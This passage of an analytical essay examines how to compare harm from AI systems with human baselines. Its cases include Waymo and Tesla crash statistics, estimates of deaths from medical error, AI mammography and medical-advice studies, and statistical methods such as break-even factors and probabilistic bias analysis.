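In September 2026 Waymo published figures covering more than 270 million driverless miles through the end of June. It claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Teoh and colleagues found a smaller reduction, 68%, mostly because they counted crashes of every severity. For crashes with injuries they found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's 82%.

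The two estimated reductions agree more closely than they should, given how much the underlying rates differ. Teoh and colleagues report 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.51 for human drivers, while Waymo reports 0.67 for its own cars and 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo's rate for its own cars is higher because it includes every reported injury, however slight. Its human rate is higher partly because it corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.57 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo says its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, but about 325 of those depend on the correction.

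The results for single cities differ a good deal more.

| City | All reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues | Injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues | Injury crashes, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 82% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 76% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 78% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | none recorded | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | not included | not included | 87% fewer |
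| All cities | 68% fewer | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |

The Austin result in the IIHS study comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. Two crashes are compatible with anything from 87% below the human rate to almost four times that rate, so the 4% increase doesn't show whether the driverless cars were more or less likely to crash than people. The paper gives the increase as 3%, probably because of rounding.

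In San Francisco, Waymo drove roughly within the city, but the human figures that Teoh and colleagues used in the IIHS study cover the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's researchers use human data for the counties where its cars operate, then give more weight to the districts where the cars drive most. Busy districts tend to have more crashes per mile. By Waymo's method, human drivers around San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.28 in the IIHS study. Correcting for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining factor of 3.6 is presumably due to geography.

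Waymo's matching is better in principle, since a taxi that works in a crowded city centre should be compared with human drivers on the same streets. But it leaves more choices to a company with an interest in the result. Waymo publishes the crash counts and mileage by district, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Its matching doesn't always favour the company either, since its reductions in Phoenix and Los Angeles are smaller than those in the IIHS study.

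The 95% figure is based on only three Waymo crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. So few crashes are compatible with a reduction of 85% to 99%. Waymo counts a crash in this group only if the police report confirms the severity, and it lists the severity as unknown if it can't get the report. Three more confirmed cases would double the ratio of actual to expected crashes from 0.05 to 0.10, which would still be very low. Waymo doesn't correct for unreported human crashes here, and Blincoe and colleagues' estimates suggest that only a small correction would be needed.

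Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million driverless miles with those for human-driven cars. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared only with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, it had 86% and 90% fewer. Koopman is right that the human baseline includes old cars, but in these data they account for only about two percentage points of each reduction.

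### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has someone in it who could get hurt, but a robotaxi on its way to a passenger is empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Of these, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with people on board. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as those with occupied cars, Waymo would have had about 40% more crashes with known or possible injuries, and its injury ratio would have been around 0.26 instead of 0.19.

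Jang measured the effect of empty cars across all operators. In human crashes reported to the police and severe enough to meet an objective standard, 65.6% of the vehicles were in crashes that injured someone. For driverless cars the share was 28.1%, which rose to 43.8% when the sample was restricted to cars with passengers. The gap shrank from 37.5 percentage points to 21.8, so empty cars explain about 42% of the original gap. These figures are per crash, so they can't be subtracted from Waymo's 82% reduction per mile. The restriction could also skew the comparison, because trips with paying passengers may follow different routes at different times from trips without them.

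Waymo responds that its injury figures include everyone in the crash, such as pedestrians and people in other cars. It adds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle also fell by 82%. The airbag result is good evidence that empty cars aren't the main reason for the lower injury rate.

Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on the claim. A comparison of how well the software and people drive should include the adjustment, because empty seats reduce injuries regardless of driving skill. The adjustment should be left out if the question is whether fewer people get hurt, since having no taxi driver means one fewer person in the car who could be injured. That benefit shrinks if robotaxis add traffic.

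### Towed cars

Towing often marks a crash as serious in police data, but an operator may tow a driverless car whenever it can't resume driving itself, even if only a sensor is damaged. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Automated cars are more often standing still when hit, so if damage alone determined which vehicle was towed, the other vehicle should be towed more often.

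The choice of which tows to count can create a spurious finding. When Jang counted any towed car as evidence of severity, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When only a tow of the other vehicle counted, no reversing crashes qualified. The share of same-direction sideswipes among driverless crashes fell from 2.2 times the human share to about a third of it.

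Companies also record the operator of a driverless car differently. Waymo enters "none", while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected crashes with "none" as the operator would get 455 from Waymo and one from another company, and might mistake them for the whole industry's record.

### Comparing crash types without mileage

Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, mainly to include companies that don't publish their mileage. The study compared 828 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes, and looked for differences that held under every definition of a reportable crash.

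Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. For crashes in which one car turned across another's path, the driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times. The single-vehicle finding is firmer because Jang could check those cases against coded data, and the language model's errors made the difference look smaller than it was. The turning finding depends more on whether the model classified the crash descriptions correctly.

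The mix of crash types can't show whether driverless cars or human drivers crash more, because a fleet that had twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. Jang gets closer to a rate by using the number of times a car is struck from behind as a stand-in for how much it drives. Among human drivers, every two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car, so the ratio of striking to struck is 1. For driverless cars it was 0.12. In the IIHS data, Waymo's driverless cars struck two vehicles from behind and were struck by 13, a ratio of 0.15.

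The weakness of this method is that a car that brakes abruptly will be hit more often, which would lower its ratio even if it were no better at avoiding the car in front.

### Missy Cummings and the threshold dispute

Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor and former NHTSA safety adviser, studied the Californian crash records of Cruise, Waymo and Zoox. According to Land Line, an American trucking magazine, she found a relatively high number of crashes and linked them to "phantom braking", in which a car stops for a hazard that isn't there, and to difficulty with the way people drive. She compared the companies' records with two human rates: 224 non-fatal crashes per 100 million miles for drivers in general on non-interstate roads, and nearly 1,400 for Uber and Lyft drivers.

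The ride-hailing rate is about six times the general rate, more likely because it includes many small collisions that the general rate leaves out than because Uber and Lyft drivers crash that much more often. Waymo's 372 driverless crashes in the IIHS sample come to about 745 per 100 million miles, which is more than three times the general rate but about half the ride-hailing rate. The same cars therefore look far worse or far better than human drivers depending on which human rate an analyst uses.

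Waymo's researchers object to comparing a company's full list of contacts with the crashes that people report to the police. They propose comparing injuries instead. Kusano et al. (2023) did this for Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles and found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. When both sides were limited to police-reported crashes, Waymo's rate was 55% lower.

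Waymo's researchers are right about the thresholds, and the IIHS study, by people who don't work for Waymo, supports them. But this doesn't resolve Cummings's point about braking. Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes. By its own figures, front-to-rear injury crashes are down 48%, compared with 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were struck from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars, though the interval just includes no difference. Phantom braking could explain the pattern, but so could the fact that a car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

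### Tesla's changing categories

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. From 2018 to 2023, the company published quarterly figures for the average distance between crashes with and without Autopilot, but not the number of crashes or miles behind them. It counted a crash only if an airbag or another active restraint deployed, so the figures can't be compared with police-reported rates, which include many milder crashes.

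Comparing Teslas with other Teslas avoids that mismatch and Koopman's objection about old cars, but it doesn't account for differences in the roads. Until November 2022, people used Autopilot almost exclusively on freeways, where there are no intersections or pedestrians, and drove manually nearly everywhere else. The crash rate with Autopilot should therefore be lower even if the system did nothing to prevent crashes.

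Tesla originally reported separate crash rates for driving without Autopilot, depending on whether active safety features such as automatic emergency braking were in use. In January 2023 it replaced the old figures with a single rate for all driving without Autopilot. The combined rate should fall between the two old ones, but Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, found that it was higher than both in eight of the 11 quarters that Goodall could check.

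For the first quarter of 2021, the old figures showed 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles for Teslas with Autopilot and 48.8 without it but with the safety features on, a reduction of 51%. The new figures showed 21.6 with Autopilot and 101.6 without, a reduction of 79%. The new rate without Autopilot is close to the old rate of 102.2 for cars with no safety features running. Yet emergency braking turns on by default at the start of every drive, and a survey of cars of various makes at service centres found 93% of front crash prevention systems switched on. For the new early 2020 rate without Autopilot to be a true average of driving with and without safety features, Teslas would have had to drive about six times as far without those features as with them.

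Tesla said it had found double-counted crashes, events in which no restraint had deployed, and invalid or duplicated mileage. Correcting these errors could explain the small change in the Autopilot rates, which averaged 3.6%, but it doesn't explain the much larger change in the comparison group. Goodall considers an unusual definition of "active safety features" and missing crash data as possible causes, and says that deciding between them would require more information from Tesla. Until Tesla provides it, the company's 2018–2023 figures can't support a claim that Autopilot is safer than a person driving the same car on the same road.

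### Deaths

The evidence on driverless cars is weakest on fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving an automated car in the federal records for their study period. Human drivers on the same kinds of road were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times, or once every 45 million miles. At that rate, people would have had about 1.1 involvements over Waymo's 50 million miles, so a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of recording none.

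By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271 million miles, enough for about six fatal crashes at the same human rate. The company doesn't publish a separate fatal crash rate because it says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its count of three crashes with serious injuries or worse includes any fatal ones, so it has had between zero and three confirmed fatal crashes. If it had none, its fatal crash rate would probably be below about 0.6 times the human rate. If it had three, the rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.5 times the human rate.

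Waymo has also reconstructed fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The results are encouraging, but Waymo was testing its own system, and it used only crashes that people had caused, so the test couldn't show which crashes only the software would cause.

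Waymo's fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely. It is weaker evidence about freeways, where speeds are higher and Waymo still has too few miles for a comparison, or about snow, which is rare in its main cities. For the other companies, even the ordinary crash rate is missing. Cruise and Zoox had 60 reportable crashes between them in the IIHS study, but without their mileage nobody can tell whether that is a good or bad record.

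## Measuring people directly when records are poor

American hospitals keep records on every patient, yet researchers' estimates of annual deaths from medical error run from about 15,000 to 400,000, a wider spread than in estimates of violent deaths in Iraq. Researchers can avoid this dispute by measuring AI and doctors under the same conditions to see whether AI does less harm. They can assign patients at random to care with or without AI, or give doctors and AI the same cases and compare their answers.

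### The dispute over deaths from medical error

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated that preventable errors killed 44,000–98,000 hospital patients a year. It relied on two studies, from 1984 and 1992. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* (2000) checked this evidence and found good support for the claim that medical care harmed patients in 2.9–3.7% of admissions, but weaker support for the claim that about half of that harm was preventable.

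In *Medical error*, Makary and Daniel (2016) applied an average death rate from later studies to all American hospital admissions in 2013 and got 251,454 deaths a year. That would make medical error the country's third most common cause of death. They thought the true number was higher, because their sources covered only documented errors among hospital inpatients. They also cited a review by James that gives a range of 210,000–400,000.

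Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, objected that the average didn't account for the uncertainty in extrapolating from the earlier studies, and that those studies couldn't show whether an error had contributed to a death. Very ill patients undergo more procedures, so more goes wrong in their care, but they may still die of their illness. Shojania's own estimate is 15,000–35,000 deaths, according to Healthy Debate (2019).

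*Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (Rodwin et al., 2020) pooled eight studies in which physicians reviewed 12,503 hospital deaths. The reviewers judged 3.1% of the deaths preventable, which corresponds to about 22,165 a year in the United States. About 7,150 of these would be patients who could have expected to live more than three months. Rodwin told Medical Xpress (2020) that the pooled studies came from Canada and Europe, so the American figure is an extrapolation too.

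Rodwin's figures imply about 715,000 hospital deaths a year in total, which gives a rough check on the other estimates.

| Estimate | Deaths from error per year | Share of 715,000 hospital deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shojania | 15,000–35,000 | 2–5% |
| Rodwin and colleagues | 22,165 | 3% |
| Institute of Medicine | 44,000–98,000 | 6–14% |
| James | 210,000–400,000 | 29–56% |
| Makary and Daniel | 251,454 | 35% |

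Makary and Daniel's figure implies that error causes more than a third of all hospital deaths, which is hard to believe. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier estimates of 6% to 27%, all below that figure. The lower estimates look more credible, but they depend on physicians' judgement of what was preventable, and experienced reviewers agree only moderately about such cases, according to a summary of Makary and Daniel's paper on a federal patient safety website. Lucian Leape, an investigator on the 1984 study, later argued that 78% of 180,000 deaths from medical care were preventable, instead of 51%. This raises the number of preventable deaths from about 92,000 to 140,000, although the total number of deaths from medical care is unchanged.

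If an AI system made a fatal error in 0.2% of admissions, it would cause 70,000 deaths a year across about 35 million admissions. That would be 0.28 times the human baseline using Makary and Daniel's figure, and 3.2 times using Rodwin's.

### A randomised trial with a concurrent control

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to care with AI or to usual care. The staff who provide usual care are a concurrent control, meaning they do the same task at the same time as the group using AI, and researchers count both groups' errors in the same way.

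*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of this kind, which enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and helped them spot suspicious areas. The trial therefore compared radiologists with and without AI, so it can't show how the software would perform alone.

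The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening finds nothing, either before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
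| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate ratio for interval cancers is 0.88, or 12% fewer with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference isn't statistically significant. Before the trial, the researchers decided they would accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI. The upper end of the interval, 18% more, is just below that limit, so they call AI-supported reading "non-inferior". For a 12% difference to be statistically significant at these rates, the trial would have needed more than five times as many women.

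The rise in detection from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant, but it doesn't by itself show that harm fell. Based on the published rates, there were about 338 cancers detected at screening with AI and 262 without, and about 82 and 93 interval cancers. Radiologists with AI detected 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up later. Chance may explain some of the gap. Some of the extra cancers may also have been growing so slowly that they would have appeared after the follow-up ended, or never. Detection improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue, so it is less likely that most of the extra cancers were harmless.

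The gain did not come with a higher rate of false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives interim results for the first 80,033 women. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, although doctors recalled slightly more women in the AI group for further tests (2.2% compared with 2.0%).

### Why the trial needed no historical error rate

The control group showed how often Swedish radiologists missed cancers during the trial, so the comparison didn't need a record of their past misses. Random assignment made the two groups similar in age, family history and anything else that affects cancer, including factors nobody measured. The same health system diagnosed the interval cancers in both groups, so any gaps in its records should leave the ratio between the groups' rates unchanged.

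A historical rate could have been a badly misleading baseline. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* covers 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service and reports that the first radiologist to read them detected only 43.7% of cancers. This figure is for one reader instead of two, and the researchers tracked cancers for 39 months, which adds many that the first reader hadn't flagged, so British radiologists are not necessarily much worse than Swedish ones. Comparing the Swedish AI group's 80.5% with this 43.7% would make AI look almost twice as good as radiologists at finding cancer.

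Historical rates also go out of date. Rodwin suggested that the alarming estimates of hospital deaths from two decades earlier might have led to more oversight and so to fewer errors. A human control group measured at the same time as the AI would reflect any such improvement.

Researchers can use a concurrent control and still measure the wrong harm. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI assistant at Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Kenya. Clinicians with the assistant made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment, but patients' reports of how they fared showed no statistically significant difference. Perhaps the study was too small to detect one, or many of the errors had little effect on patients. The study supports a claim about errors, but a claim about harm would need a larger study.

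### Giving people and AI the same cases

When random assignment isn't possible, researchers can give people and AI the same cases and score both against an answer key. For mammograms, most of the correct answers become known over time, because missed cancers eventually appear. In the British study, the AI detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with the first reader's 43.7%, but raised slightly more false alarms. The comparison may have been biased against the AI, because doctors could immediately confirm a cancer that a radiologist flagged, while one that only the AI flagged counted as a success only if it came to light within 39 months.

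Medical advice has no answer key, so researchers ask other doctors to judge it. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits to an American online urgent care clinic. Physician judges rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations and 67.1% of the treating physicians' decisions as optimal. The AI's advice was better in 20.8% of visits, the physician's in 11.3%, and the rest were ties. However, the judges knew which recommendations came from the AI, and the sample included only visits in which the AI was confident enough to make a recommendation. The treating physicians could also have read the AI's advice first, so their decisions weren't a purely human baseline.

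Google researchers and a Boston hospital tested a medical chatbot called AMIE on 100 patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), doctors rated treatment plans from AMIE and from the patients' own clinicians without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in safety, but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. AMIE could not examine the patients. The clinicians had received AMIE's conversation with the patient and its list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, so the study did not compare AMIE with clinicians working without it.

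### Scoring harmful advice: NOHARM

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much harm medical advice could do. They used 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, with details altered to protect the patients. For these cases they compiled 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale for whether its benefits outweighed its harms. An adviser could err by recommending a harmful action or omitting a necessary one.

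In the first version, the best of 31 language models gave advice that could cause severe harm in about 9% of cases, and the worst did so in 22%. Simply reassuring the patient could cause severe harm in 29% of cases. The 2026 version, which covers newer models, reports a range of 2.9% to 24.6%, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

For a human baseline, ten internal medicine specialists answered 30 of the cases in the first version without using AI. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians on safety (interval 7.0 to 12.5), and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower than the physicians. The claim that AI gives safer advice than doctors is therefore true of only some models. Because the score weights errors by severity, a lead of 9.7 points doesn't mean 9.7% fewer harmed patients.

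The scoring may have disadvantaged the physicians. Omissions made up 77% of the models' severe errors. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 version that their automated grader often marked an action as missing if the answer only implied it. A busy doctor who doesn't write down obvious follow-up steps could lose points for harm that would never happen. They also used eight language models to generate the list of possible actions, so the list may have left out good actions that only a doctor would have thought of.

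The 2026 version adds a trial that combines identical cases with random assignment. Each of 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary reference works, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Because every physician worked under all three conditions, differences in skill largely cancel out. Access to AI significantly improved the plans, though many physicians hardly used it. Plans that combined the physicians' own work with all of the AI's suggestions would have scored higher than either alone. The trial is better evidence about physicians working with AI than the comparison of ten internists with the best of 31 models.

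### How well developers document their human tests

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of AI models. They concluded that their methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure reliably how people and AI differ. They offer a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, based on research on measurement and AI evaluation.

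Details that papers leave out about how they tested people can change whether people or AI models score higher. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the papers behind 101 benchmarks that test AI models with questions about images. Only 49 of the papers reported a human baseline. Of those, 28 didn't say how many people took part, and only one gave a time limit.

Kang and colleagues then tested 153 people on questions from ten of the benchmarks. Participants who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question were right 66.9% of the time. Accuracy was 81.0% when the question came first and there was no time limit. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people in the first condition and six in the second. On a benchmark called V*, which asks about small details in large images, the published human score is 99%, but participants reached at most 61%. This may be partly because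 they couldn't zoom in. Kang and colleagues recommend allowing zooming for detailed images or labelling the score as limited by the display.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, a developer that uses a human baseline should describe who took the test, how it recruited them and got them to perform well, how they scored, and how their test differed from the AI's. A developer without a baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. STREAM covers only reporting, so a developer could meet the standard with a bad test if it documented the test fully.

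In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked reports on three models from spring 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro) against the standard. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

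A baseline can mislead when people and models take different versions of a test. For one of the added scores, from a virology test, the experts had to choose every correct answer, while Gemini had to choose only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier format and 44% on the harder one, so a model could appear to beat the experts just because its test was easier.

### Where direct measurement falls short

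A test can make people look worse than they are at their jobs. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a review in which AI outperformed radiologists in reader studies, where radiologists read a set of mammograms for research. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.87 and the radiologists 0.81. But AI did only about as well as radiologists had done in real screening. Perhaps radiologists take more care when a patient depends on the answer, or perhaps the studies used unusually hard mammograms.

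An AI system can also change between the test and real use. When the British researchers ran their mammography system at 12 working sites, the new data differed enough from the old that they had to adjust the system's threshold for flagging cancer.

Tests rarely include enough cases to reveal rare, serious harms. A supervising physician watched each of the AMIE chatbot's 100 conversations and never had to stop one for safety. But a chatbot that needed stopping in 3% of conversations would have about a one in 20 chance of getting through 100 without an interruption. Researchers would need about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

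The people who volunteer may not be typical either. Wu and colleagues recruited their 101 physicians through social media and hospital mailing lists, and 47 of them already used AI daily or often. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports that AI help doubled the share of recommended steps in doctors' plans for specialist cases, from 30.2% to 60.4%, but only nine primary care physicians took part. AMIE's patients had to speak English and own a computer, and the study excluded pregnant women and anyone seeking help for mental health. These limits narrow whom the human baseline represents, even when the measurements are accurate.

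For many harms, a randomised trial would be unethical. The Swedish trial was acceptable because radiologists still read every mammogram. Researchers testing AMIE kept its treatment plans from patients and their clinicians. An army can't randomly assign neighbourhoods to be bombed with or without AI. It could give analysts and software the same footage from past strikes, but the correct answers would still depend on the disputed investigations into who was a civilian. In a mock village, researchers would know which actors were playing civilians, but the soldiers would know that a wrong choice wouldn't kill anyone and that they wouldn't be shot at if they waited.

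## Carrying disagreement about the baseline into the result

In most wars, nobody can run a trial or a realistic test, so the analyst has to rely on rival counts. In a hypothetical conflict, human planners and an AI-assisted team carry out the same number of strikes. The official register lists 100 civilian deaths from the human-planned strikes, while a household survey implies 153, the same ratio of survey to register as in Gaza. Investigators have found all 120 civilian deaths from the AI-assisted strikes. The AI-assisted strikes therefore killed 20% more civilians than the human-planned ones if the register is right, but 22% fewer if the survey is right.

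Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, uses the term "dueling certitudes" for contradictory conclusions that rest on different assumptions and are each stated as if certain. An analyst can avoid adding to them in several ways, some of which require little more than division.

### A ratio for every defensible baseline

The least demanding procedure is to calculate the rate ratio under each baseline that a well-informed person could defend, and publish all of them:

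ratio under baseline *i* = AI harm rate ÷ human harm rate according to baseline *i*

The table does this for the invented conflict. Its last row copies the Gaza survey's result without the interviewing team whose figures critics dispute.

| Human baseline | Human deaths (95% interval) | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Register | 100 | 1.20 |
| Survey | 153 (130–177) | 0.78 (0.68–0.93) |
| Survey without the disputed team | 131 (110–151) | 0.92 (0.80–1.09) |

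The result to report is a range of ratios, from 0.78 to 1.20, with the baseline behind each end. The table also shows that the next thing to investigate is how complete the register is. The AI-assisted strikes did less harm if it caught fewer than 83% of the deaths from human-planned strikes (100 ÷ 120), so nobody has to settle the exact toll. If this register were as incomplete as Gaza's, which seems to have caught 60% to 80% of deaths, the AI-assisted strikes would have done less harm.

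Social scientists use a broader version of this procedure called multiverse analysis. As *Visualizing vastness* describes it, researchers run every reasonable version of an analysis and compare their preferred result with the full range of results.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the analyst counts both sides the same way. If the register recorded 65% of the deaths on each side, it would list 78 of the 120 AI-assisted deaths, and the ratio would be 78 ÷ 100, or 0.78. A survey of both sides gives the same ratio (120 ÷ 153).

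This works only if the records contain few false entries. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* tested this with simulated data. When tests missed the same share of infections in vaccinated and unvaccinated people and never gave a false positive, the estimated effect was within about 3% of the truth. When 1% of uninfected people tested positive, the vaccine looked less effective than it was, by a factor of 1.08 to 1.38. False entries pull a ratio towards 1 because they add harm that neither side caused to both counts. If the register contained 20 invented deaths on each side, the ratio would be 98 ÷ 120, or 0.82.

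### The break-even factor

Sometimes there is one baseline and a suspicion that it is wrong. The analyst can then ask how wrong it would have to be for the claim to reverse:

break-even factor = 1 ÷ observed ratio

Waymo's ratio of 0.32 (1.28 ÷ 4.06 crashes per million miles) gives a break-even factor of about 3.2. For Waymo's cars to be no safer than people, the human crash count would have to be about 3.2 times as complete as Waymo's. Police records include about 47% of human crashes, by the federal estimate, so Waymo's count would have to include less than 15% of its actual crashes for the cars to be no safer.

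Converting the factor back into cases helps show whether that is plausible. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars and excluded 308 as too minor to report. To reach the break-even number of 203, they would have to have wrongly excluded 139 of the 308, or 45%. Even if they wrongly excluded every crash with signs of police involvement, roughly 49 at the 16% rate they found, the ratio would be only 0.56.

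Researchers should also calculate the factor at the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. For Waymo that end is 0.40, which gives a factor of 2.5. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, recommend this for a related statistic and cite a review in which 33 of 87 articles had left it out. They also advise researchers to name specific biases and compare the result with biases of known size. They give no cut-off for a "large" value because what counts as large depends on the subject.

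Results for single cities are less robust. The factor is 4.2 in Phoenix but only 1.5 in San Francisco. Jang's language model labeled about 1.24 times as many crashes reportable as the IIHS researchers did, and that correction alone would remove half of San Francisco's margin. Austin's ratio is slightly above 1 before any correction.

The statistic that VanderWeele and Mathur discuss, the E-value, applies the same idea to confounders. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula. In terms of the break-even factor *F*, it is:

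E-value = *F* + √(*F* × (*F* − 1))

For Waymo this is 5.8, or 4.4 at the end of the confidence interval. A confounder could account for the whole difference if, for example, it were 5.8 times as common in Waymo's driving as in human driving and also cut crashes per mile by a factor of 5.8. Slow streets are the obvious candidate. Waymo's crashes were about six times as likely as human ones to happen on them, so the first condition may nearly hold. The second would require slow city streets to have about a sixth as many reportable crashes per mile as other non-freeway roads, which seems unlikely, though nobody has the mileage data to check.

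A 3.2-fold difference in harm between AI and people is strong evidence for cars, but it would be weak evidence for airstrikes because independent and official counts of the same campaign can differ by a factor of 5.9 or more.

### Probabilistic bias analysis

The break-even factor shows how large an error would have to be, but not how likely it is. Probabilistic bias analysis adds that by treating each capture fraction as uncertain. It rearranges the formula for missing records:

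true ratio = observed ratio × (human capture fraction ÷ AI capture fraction)

The analyst chooses a probability distribution for each capture fraction. A computer then draws a value from each distribution, calculates the ratio, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the ratios gives an interval that includes uncertainty about the capture fractions.

In the invented conflict, the AI's capture fraction is 1 and the observed ratio, using the register, is 1.20. If an analyst thinks the register caught between 50% and 100% of human-planned deaths, most likely around 75%, and represents this with a Beta(2,2) distribution, which is a symmetrical hump, the median ratio is 0.90, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.14. The AI does less harm in 74% of the draws. Chance variation in the two counts widens the interval to roughly 0.6 to 1.3, and it widens further if deaths cluster in a few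 strikes. An analyst who trusts the register more, and puts the fraction at between 80% and 100%, would find that the AI does less harm in only 7% of draws.

The distribution therefore needs outside evidence. As *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* points out, researchers can't work out these values from the data they are correcting. They usually take them from validation studies, which check a sample of the records against a better source. MSF did a small study of this kind when it searched the Gaza ministry's database for its staff's dead relatives. If the sources support a range but no particular value within it, a flat-topped distribution is more suitable than one with a single peak. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* used one that treats all values from 0.80 to 0.90 as equally likely and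 falls to zero at 0.75 and 0.95.

It also helps to separate uncertainty about the record from chance in the report. *First-line opioid agonist treatment as prevention*, a study of drug users in Vancouver, found a ratio of 0.54, with an ordinary interval from 0.25 to 1.17. Correcting for wrongly recorded outcomes moved the ratio to 0.49. The interval was 0.31 to 0.80 with recording uncertainty alone, but 0.22 to 1.13 with chance included. A reader who saw only the narrower interval would think the treatment had a clear effect.

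#### The Gaza example

Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues applied this approach to Gaza, mainly to estimate life expectancy. They let the reporting rate in their model vary by age and sex. For each group, they took the upper and lower limits from the capture-recapture study by Jamaluddine and colleagues and used a Beta(2,2) distribution that peaks midway between them. Across the groups, the rate could range from about 30% to 97%. It averaged 86% for men aged 45 to 59 and was lowest for people over 60.

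Their estimate is 78,318 deaths from the conflict by the end of 2024, with an interval from 70,614 to 87,504. To test how much such results depend on the reporting rate, they substituted a distribution that assumed less underreporting and allowed for some overcounting. This made estimated life expectancy in Gaza about ten years higher than the original estimates of 42.3 years for 2023 and 40.4 for 2024. The reporting rate was the largest source of uncertainty they modelled.

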